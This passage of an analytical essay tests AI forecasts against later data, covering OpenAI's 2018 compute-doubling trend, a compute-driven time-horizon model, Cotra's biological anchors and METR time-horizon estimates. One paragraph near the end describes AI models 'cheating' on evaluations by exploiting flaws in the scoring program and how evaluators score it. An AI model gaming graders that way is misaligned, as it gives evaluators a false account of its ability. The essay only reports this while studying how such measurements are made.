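Few developers published their compute, so OpenAI estimated it in two ways. One method multiplied the number of arithmetic operations in the network by the number of training examples, which gave about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet. The other multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually a third, which gave about 5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed to be right to within a factor of two or three. Its estimate for Google's translation system was less certain, because the published details described a smaller run than the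 one behind the product. OpenAI scaled that estimate up by a factor of about 32, halfway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale.

OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. In an appendix, it listed some recent results that needed little compute, but it left them out of the analysis. The selection was not entirely consistent, because the chart includes DQN, an early game-playing system that used about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. Such a low point near the start of the series makes the fitted line steeper.

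OpenAI's forecast was cautious. It thought the trend could last "several more years" if companies had enough economic incentive, and wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". It also said that past trends could not show how long this one would last, and that cost and physics would eventually limit it. Some readers drew bolder conclusions. According to Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence might plausibly arrive soon.

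The same record can be placed in the four groups of data described earlier.

| Group | Data behind the 3.4-month forecast |
|---|---|
| Fitting data | Compute estimates for the charted systems |
| Shaping data | Results left out for using little compute; what OpenAI knew about runs before 2012 |
| Known but unused data | Hardware prices and budgets, which OpenAI cited only when discussing the future |
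| Data not yet available | Every run after May 2018, including GPT-3 and GPT-4 |

The runs before 2012 are the hardest to classify. OpenAI published estimates for them only in a later addendum, which found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012. But OpenAI had explained in the original post that few researchers used graphics chips for machine learning before 2012, so it already had some idea that growth had been slower. By Douglas and Magnus's rule, a judge should presume that this knowledge influenced the choice of start date.

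A judge also has to check which version of a forecast she is reading. AI Impacts, a research group that copied the original announcement, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later changed to 3.4. This difference is trivial, but an undated correction to a forecast could matter a great deal.

### What the fit supported on publication day

If growth was exponential, the runs strongly supported the past growth rate. AlphaGo Zero appeared 61 months after AlexNet, and a 300,000-fold increase in compute is 18.2 doublings, so these two systems alone give a doubling time of about 3.35 months. The growth was so large that even if both compute estimates were wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

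How well the runs supported exponential growth itself depends on the alternative it is compared with. They all but ruled out a continuation of Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density about every two years, which by OpenAI's calculation would have produced only a sevenfold increase. A burst of growth is a more serious alternative. In December 2015 the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2 used about 49 times as much compute as AlexNet, more than any earlier run for which OpenAI published its calculations. A further 6,000-fold increase came in the next 22 months.

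| Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2015 | 49-fold | 7 months |
| December 2015 to October 2017 | About 6,000-fold | 1.7 months |

Steady exponential growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have reached about 3,200 times AlexNet's compute by the end of 2015. Deep Speech 2 fell short of that by a factor of about 65, far more than OpenAI's margin of error. OpenAI also divided the period into eras, each with its own way of using more chips at once. The data therefore gave little reason to prefer a steady exponential to a burst, and may have favored the burst.

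As with any fitted trend, the data gave almost no evidence about whether the growth would continue, but OpenAI's own cost figures gave some. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs had cost a few million dollars and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away". But a 3.4-month doubling time multiplies compute by about 11.5 each year. At that rate, the hardware cost of the largest run would grow from $5 million to the world's entire hardware budget in five years, or in six if chips gave 50% more computing per dollar each year. In July, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

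Garfinkel pointed out that people could also read the trend as evidence against very capable systems arriving early. If progress from 2012 to 2017 took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, and nobody can afford another such increase, progress may slow. The same 15 runs can therefore lead one reader to expect these systems sooner and another to expect them later, depending on what each believes about budgets.

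| Account | Doubling every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2017 | Continued doubling at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Strong support against Moore's law, little or none against a burst | Depends almost entirely on the judge's prior |
| Worrall | Support for anyone who already accepts exponential growth | None from the fitted runs |
| Mayo | A fairly severe test, because slower growth would have given a longer doubling time | No test, because the fit would look the same just before a slowdown |
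| Barnes | Not a novel success, because OpenAI got the rate from the runs | OpenAI gave no probability, so it risked little credibility |

### What later runs showed

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They refitted the growth rate over the period OpenAI had studied and over the years since.

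| Period | Systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Whole period | 93 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |

With twice as many systems, they found nearly the same past growth rate as OpenAI, so the part of the forecast with the best support on publication day held up. In the last row, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half because the two fitted lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a drop by a factor of 20, so a single line through both halves has to be flatter than either. Extending the first line would have given a forecast that started far too high and grew too fast.

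Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain this with two trends. In their account, the compute used by ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months, while from late 2015 a few large companies began a separate series of much bigger runs whose compute doubled about every ten months. One of their reasons was that two trends fit the years after 2017 better. But they had already seen the data from those years when they divided the systems. They say they picked out the large ones by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that would select them. The better fit is therefore accommodation, although other thresholds gave similar growth rates.

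AlphaGo Zero caused much of the confusion. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates that it cost $35 million to train and that GPT-3, released in 2020, cost $4.6 million. They also cite a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold between the two. The 2018 line ended at an unusually expensive project, which made growth look faster before it and slower after it.

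Epoch AI, a research institute that several of the same researchers founded, repeated the analysis in 2024 with about three times as many compute estimates. It looked at frontier systems (those among the ten largest when released) and left out AlphaGo Zero and a related system. A line with a bend around January 2018 fit better than a straight one in all 1,000 resamplings of the data, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. After the bend, compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. If the bend was real, growth slowed a few months before OpenAI published its trend, though the bend's date is uncertain by more than a year either way.

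According to the latest figure, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. OpenAI's rate was 11.5-fold a year.

GPT-4 shows how much this matters. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. Extending the 2018 line from AlphaGo Zero's compute gives:

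- AlphaGo Zero: 300,000 × 5 × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP
- Doublings by March 2023: 65 / 3.4 = 19.1
- Projected largest run: 1.5 × 10²³ × 2^19.1 ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the projection was about 4,000 times too high, or 12 doublings. Even if the fitted line passed at a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's compute and GPT-4 used three times Epoch AI's estimate, the projection would still be more than 100 times too high.

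This refutes continued growth at the 2018 rate until 2023, which OpenAI had not predicted, but not exponential growth in general. Compute rose about 70-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, doubling about every five and a half months.

Epoch also checked whether its growth rate would have predicted GPT-4's compute. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four- to fivefold a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to GPT-4's estimated compute. But Epoch had fitted that rate to data that included GPT-4. When it used only runs from before GPT-3, it got 3.2-fold a year for notable systems and 6.9-fold for frontier ones, which project to about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls within that range, but the range covers a factor of nine, and many other methods would also have passed this test.

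### How little is public about recent models

Testing the trend on the models of 2026 is much harder. Even for GPT-4, Epoch rates its own estimate as low-precision. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, none later than mid-2025. Eight have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch still listed Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later. Nobody has reported a run that large, but companies disclose so little that this is hardly evidence of a slowdown.

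When developers give no details, Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Someone who infers compute from test scores also cannot cite the agreement between the two as evidence that compute produces ability, because that would use the same scores twice.

A model's training compute has become less informative. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted effort from pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to the later stages that teach it to reason. A forecaster who recorded GPT-5 as a miss for the compute trend would be right about the number, but OpenAI was still expanding. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five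 leading developers use. These estimates help show whether companies are still growing, but not how much compute went into any one model.

### Inferring a cause from two steady trends

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two quantities that grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. One is the time horizon that METR measures, which doubled about every seven months, and the other is the compute that developers used for research and training. They conclude that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon will halve too.

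Their model has three steps. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. Developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple, m, of the growth rate of E. If final training runs and experiments also keep constant shares of all research compute, then

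growth of horizon = e × (1 + m) × growth of research compute

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since both growth rates were steady, e must have been steady too, so the horizon is a power law in effective compute.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that only compute improves algorithms, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is open to dispute. The assumption excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew by about 60% a year, they find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That result depends on an earlier estimate of how much researchers and compute each contribute.

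Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them shows the effect of compute with the algorithms held fixed. The researchers measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. If e is constant, the logarithm of the horizon plotted against the logarithm of compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

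A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the 30 data points, after allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level. The larger Llama models had trained on the same amount of text as the smaller ones, which is an inefficient use of compute. Correcting for this raised the 91% to 95% and gave an e of about 0.45. At that value, ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

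This is better evidence than the two trends, because here compute varied while the algorithms and the date stayed roughly the same. But the 30 points come from only two families, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not call the result decisive, and they did not test the other half of the model, the link between experiments and better algorithms.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that link. If training compute grows fivefold a year, which is about 2.3 doublings, an e of 0.45 yields about one doubling of the horizon a year. METR's seven-month doubling time means about 1.7 doublings a year. Roughly 40% of the growth must therefore have come from better algorithms, and the experiment cannot show whether those improvements came from experiments, researchers' ideas or something else.

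### Why the trends cannot settle it

The history of two steady trends also cannot show how much of the horizon's growth compute caused. Suppose compute doubles every six months and the horizon every seven. One explanation is that compute causes all the growth in the horizon. Another is that the horizon would have grown at the same rate anyway, perhaps because researchers keep having good ideas. A third is that compute and the other cause each account for half the growth. All three predict the same straight line on a logarithmic graph, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, no matter how many years of steady data there are. The number of AI researchers or the money invested in AI would fit just as well as compute if it had also grown steadily.

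The explanations make different predictions only when the growth rate of one series changes. In the table's hypothetical case, the growth rate of compute halves, so compute doubles every 12 months, and the horizon starts at 10 hours.

| Horizon growth due to compute | New doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14 months | 33 hours |
| Half | 9.3 months | 59 hours |
| None | 7 months | 108 hours |

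If measurements were accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, two years would be enough to tell the extreme cases apart, but not to tell either from the middle case with much confidence. The apparent slowdown in compute around 2018 might have served as such a test, but METR's series begins in 2019. METR has found that horizons have doubled faster since 2024, while Epoch's estimate of growth in training compute has stayed near fivefold. This is some evidence against training compute being the only cause, though total research compute may have grown faster than the compute used for final runs.

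A suitable slowdown may be coming. Epoch AI found that longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. Developers may reach that limit around 2027. Without the contribution from lengthening runs, fivefold growth would become about threefold. Epoch AI also notes that the leading companies have been expanding faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, which they cannot do forever.

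What we could learn from a slowdown depends on its cause. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final runs behind its released models. A limit on the length of final runs could leave the other 90% growing as before, which would break the assumption of constant shares. If companies ran short of money instead, they would probably cut chips and hiring together. Whitfill and colleagues point out that their equation would then still hold even if researchers matter. Such a slowdown therefore could not show whether researchers matter. We would learn the most from a chip shortage that hit only some companies, while all of them kept their staff.

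Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, an AI system reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the flattening in their experiment is real, the delays are even longer.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used compute differently in a 2020 forecast. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based that estimate on reference points, or anchors, from biology, and then projected when somebody could afford that much compute. Her median date was about 2050.

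The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs by the age of 30. At very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. She gave most of the rest to anchors in between, which were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

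She did not fit the anchors to AI's past performance, so a successful forecast would have been use-novel evidence for them. So far, later data have mostly tested her other inputs.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | About $500 million for all OpenAI's final runs in 2024 |
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubled every 1.7 years since 2023 |
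| Compute needed for a given result | Halves every 2 to 3 years | Halves about every 7 months |
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs passed this without human-level AI |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ FLOP | Untested |

The first two rows come from Epoch's estimates. Starting from the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3, Cotra's assumptions about cost and price imply that the largest run would grow about 3.9-fold a year up to 2025. That is just below Epoch's interval of four- to sixfold, and far closer to it than OpenAI's 2018 rate. She deserves credit for this part because she could not have fitted it to runs that had not happened yet.

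Her assumption about algorithms did badly. Whitfill and colleagues' seven-month estimate is very uncertain, but even the slow end of their range is about a year. The estimate also includes improvements made after pre-training, so it covers slightly more than Cotra had in mind.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses the same brain figures and notes that frontier runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023. He concludes that AI algorithms are still worse than the brain's in many areas. This refutes the simplest reading of the lifetime anchor, which is that this much compute is enough with the available algorithms, but it barely affects the forecast as a whole. If the anchor had implied an 80% chance of success by now, its weight would fall from 5% to about 1%, and the combined weight of the other possibilities would rise from 95% to about 99%.

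Erdil still prefers such reasoning to extrapolation for tasks that AI cannot yet do, because people who extrapolated from 2016 systems missed nearly everything that matters about 2025 systems. He assumes that the compute needed to discover good enough algorithms could lie anywhere between what developers have already spent and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely. A thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 then gives about a 20% chance of success, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. His point about past extrapolations is fair, but the 20% comes almost entirely from how he spread the probability, which he did not base on any measurement of AI systems.

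A judge can credit Cotra's inputs separately because each has its own evidence. But accurate spending figures do not make a comparison with the brain more likely to be right, and the forecast date depends on both. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, so the newer date accommodates what she had learned since 2020.

Even a correct date would not show that the anchors were right, because errors in the inputs can cancel. Over ten years, algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed every 30 months reduces it 16-fold, while progress that halves it every seven months reduces it about 145,000-fold. If transformative AI arrived when Cotra expected, but algorithms had improved at the faster rate for just ten of the years before then, her estimate of the compute it required could have been too low by a factor of about 9,000.

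## A time-horizon trend, judged as later models were measured

Cotra's forecast may take decades to resolve, but new results have tested METR's time-horizon trend every few months since March 2025, because METR has kept measuring newer models. By April 2025 there were two growth rates on record, and we can compare both with the results for later models to see which predicted better.

### Two growth rates from one study

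*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure of progress. The team assembled 170 tasks, of which 66 were single steps that take a software developer up to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others took from one minute to about 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. The team wrote the short tasks before seeing how AI systems did on them, so AI results could not have shaped these tasks.

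Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The logistic curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted to each model's results has this formula:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, σ is the logistic function, and the slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, a model with a 60-minute horizon has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 12 minutes.

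The study covered 13 leading models from 2019 onward. The newest, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released in February 2025 and had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of about seven months, and the team added that growth might have sped up in 2024.

A later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) added OpenAI's o3 and gave the doubling time as 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Models from 2024 alone gave 143 days. The paper expressed little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025, which rested on seven models. The AI 2027 forecasters had already cited a METR doubling time of about 3.5 months, or 107 days, from 2024 onward. The test below uses 120 days for the faster trend, which is between the 107-day and 143-day estimates.

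The model o3 came out in April 2025 and landed well above the long-run line, which counted against the seven-month rate published in March. But the 207-day figure is based partly on o3, so o3 can't also test it. Neither rate is based on GPT-5 or any later model.

### Three later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a convenient starting point. In January 2026, METR re-estimated many models on a larger set of tasks and put this model's horizon at 60 minutes. The table extends both rates from there, with all horizons in minutes.

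| Model | Released | Predicted at 207 days | Predicted at 120 days | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 | 155 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 290 | 320 | 170 to 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 191 | 443 | 719 | 300 to 3,960 |

The last interval, 5 to 66 hours, comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). All three predictions at the slower rate fall below METR's intervals, and all three at the faster rate fall inside them. The 143-day rate would have given predictions of 133, 225 and 321 minutes, which also fall inside the intervals.

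Picking other models would probably not have changed the result. Lee reports that the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, so GPT-5.2's horizon was about six hours. The slower rate predicted 2.6 hours for GPT-5.2, and the faster rate predicted 5.3 hours.

To turn the comparison into a likelihood ratio, a judge has to specify how far METR's estimates typically fall from a trend. The interval for GPT-5 spans about two doublings, which implies a typical error of about half a doubling. The 60-minute starting value has an error of about 0.44 of a doubling. The combined error is about 0.7 of a doubling for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and about 1 for Opus 4.6, whose interval is wider. Assuming bell-shaped errors of these sizes, the results are as follows.

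| Model | Doublings above the 207-day prediction | Doublings above the 120-day prediction | Likelihood ratio for the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 0.47 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.91 | 0.70 | 4.9 |

All three comparisons start from the same estimate of 60 minutes, so their results are not independent. If that estimate is too low, every later model looks too far ahead. Multiplying the three ratios gives 39 to 1, which is too high because it ignores this shared error. Treating the starting error as common to all three, and the other errors as independent, reduces the combined ratio to about 9.5 to 1. A judge who began at 3 to 1 in favor of the slower rate, because six years of data supported it, would end at about 3 to 1 in favor of the faster one.

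Even 9.5 may be too high. The models attempted mostly the same tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that errors are highly correlated between models, since a batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Comparing one model with another cancels some of that error, but not if the unusually easy tasks are mainly the long ones, which only the newest models can do. Three models released within six months may also reflect a single burst of progress.

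The evidence against a halt is stronger. If horizons had levelled off at o3's 121 minutes, an estimate of 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 would have been very surprising. That estimate alone favors the faster rate over a halt by about 20 to 1. It is harder to say whether growth is still accelerating, because the doubling times implied by the three estimates, measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are 89, 113 and 97 days and do not steadily shorten.

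### The same models at 80% reliability

METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% success as very similar, and in the 2025 paper their doubling times were 207 and 204 days. But the next two models in the table below look quite different at 80%. The predictions start from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon that the AI 2027 forecasters used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Predicted at 207 days | Predicted at 120 days | Published 80% horizon |
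|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26 minutes | 39 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 minutes | 73 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 1 hour | About 2.5 hours | About 4 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a typical error of 0.7 doublings, it favors the slower rate by about 6 to 1, but the same model's 50% horizon favors the faster rate. Anyone using only results through the end of 2025 could have supported either rate by choosing the success level.

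When METR published GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, the forecaster tdko called it strong evidence against the accelerating curve in AI 2027 (*tdko's shortform*). That curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5's result seemed to confirm tdko's conclusion. Then, in early 2026, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found an 80% horizon of about four hours. The curve had greatly overestimated the horizon for 2025, but it reached four hours only a few months too early.

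Part of the disagreement between the 50% and 80% results may be noise. METR fits a separate slope β for each model, and the curve for Opus 4.5 was unusually flat, with a 50% horizon more than ten times its 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared this method with one that gives every model the same slope, which a METR researcher had already tried. They fitted both methods to some families of tasks and tested them on the others, and the shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must grow at the same rate.

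### Why the 89-day rate needs newer models

In January 2026, METR published new estimates and reported that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Extrapolating at that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes gives 215 minutes at the release of GPT-5, close to METR's estimate of 214. The same calculation gives 503 minutes for Opus 4.5, well above METR's estimate of 320. METR used both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 to calculate the rate, and a rate's agreement with the models it was fitted to cannot show that it will last.

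The rate also depended on the choice of tasks. On the old set, the time horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024. For models since 2023, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131, mainly because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well. A single line through the whole series can hide a change of pace, as it can with training compute.

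A fair test of the 89-day rate needs models that METR measured afterwards. GPT-5.2 may not qualify, because METR added it on 4 February, six days after announcing the rate, and says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR had therefore probably seen some of GPT-5.2's results before the announcement, even if it left them out of the fit. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, is a cleaner but weak test. The next table projects three of METR's January rates forward from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes.

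| Doubling time | Horizon when Opus 4.6 came out | Horizon in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 9.4 hours | 92 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 7.9 hours | 37 hours |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 6.9 hours | 19 hours |

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is closest to the 89-day prediction. But with a typical error of one doubling, it favors that rate over the 196-day one by only about 1.3 to 1, because the two Anthropic models are 73 days apart. By late November the predictions differ almost fivefold, which would make a much better test. But all three predictions for that date are above 16 hours, and METR warns that its January suite cannot measure such horizons reliably.

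Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit, and METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Extending the two 2025 trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of nearly four hours if the doubling time is 207 days and about ten hours if it is 120 days. If the typical error this close to the limit is 1.5 doublings, a result of at least 16 hours is about four times as probable at the faster rate. The result is only weak evidence on whether a doubling time of 89 days fits better still, because METR would have reported both 20 hours and 60 hours as "at least 16".

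Some forecasters proposed an alternative to continued rapid growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post about the January revision, forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep expanding it as quickly once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. This argument gives a judge a reason, independent of the curve's shape, to expect a slowdown.

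### How changes in the measurement weaken the test

The forecasts of early 2025 concerned METR's original tasks, but the estimates in the main comparison come from a revised suite, for which METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. METR's older estimates, which used the original tasks, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes. From that start, the slower rate predicts 97 minutes for GPT-5 and 140 for Opus 4.5, and the faster rate predicts 144 and 271. The older estimates for the two models were 138 and 289, close to the faster rate's predictions. Yet the likelihood ratios fall to about 1.3 and 1.7, because GPT-5's estimate is also nearer to the slower prediction than in the main comparison, and the older interval for Opus 4.5 was very wide.

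In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. According to its note from that month, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the mistake had inflated recent models' horizons, and fixing it lowered them by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 used above includes the correction, but those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate it. If those two fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed the same, the likelihood ratios for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would drop from 2.4 and 3.3 to about 1.7 and 1.8.

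The longest tasks are a more serious weakness. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. The revised suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but people completed timed attempts at only five of them, and METR estimated the length of the rest. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be and Opus 4.6's true horizon is therefore six hours, its likelihood ratio for the faster rate falls from 4.9 to about 1.4. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

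Evaluators must also choose how to score cheating, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator drops those runs. METR normally has several people review suspicious runs before it settles the scores. In June 2026 it gave three time-horizon values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not regard them as robust. If a forecaster picked whichever value lay closest to her curve, the match would give her forecast very little support.

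Gaps in the record also matter. METR publishes a model's horizon once it has an estimate it trusts, and its list of recent models without a published horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR says its capacity is limited, and there is no sign that it hides unwelcome results. But models near the top of the scale are harder to measure, so the strongest models may be the most likely to be missing.

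Excluding unreliable measurements can also bias a new trend fitted to METR's data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule of leaving out models whose horizons exceed 16 hours. The rule removes the least reliable values, but it also removes models that beat the trend by enough to pass the limit, while keeping models that fall below the trend. The fitted line is therefore likely to be too flat near the limit. The paper also backtests the trend and rightly says that this cannot validate the future path.

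### Disputes over what a horizon measures

Many critics accept that the line on METR's graph has risen but dispute what follows from it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He thinks the tasks are contrived and the people timed on them are a small, biased sample.

METR grants much of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, since programs can score them and they rarely involve other people. It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. But it defends the growth rate with a comparison by Kwa and colleagues, who rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace.

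The choice of people to time can change the level of the horizons. In METR's test of models on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. But if every task took a tenth of the time METR assigns to it, every horizon would shrink tenfold and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin's objection affects the doubling time only if the proportional error changes with task length, which is possible given how few human timings there are for long tasks.

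In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus is mainly concerned with reliability. He points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software tasks, so Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon does not mean it can do most things a person can do in that time. METR agrees, but replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar. The 80% horizons of late 2025 give some reason to doubt that, at least over periods of less than a year.

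In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on real work, using data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. He puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. His estimates for the models on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He inferred these from the models' scores on Epoch's index of general capability, using the past relation between that index and METR's horizons, not from METR's measurements of the models themselves.

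Naam notes that METR expected a gap, since an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed on its tasks. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. More importantly, he claims that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend implies. A fixed gap would not change the doubling time, but a widening gap means that the trend does not hold for such work. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the models improve. Still, this kind of measurement could show that METR's growth rate is specific to its benchmark.

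Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up, on three measures. It was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. The paper warns that other abilities may not have sped up.

The scale itself is also disputed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether ability is growing exponentially. This objection may also apply to time horizons. Although they are measured in minutes, a doubling may be a larger step in ability at one point on the scale than at another.

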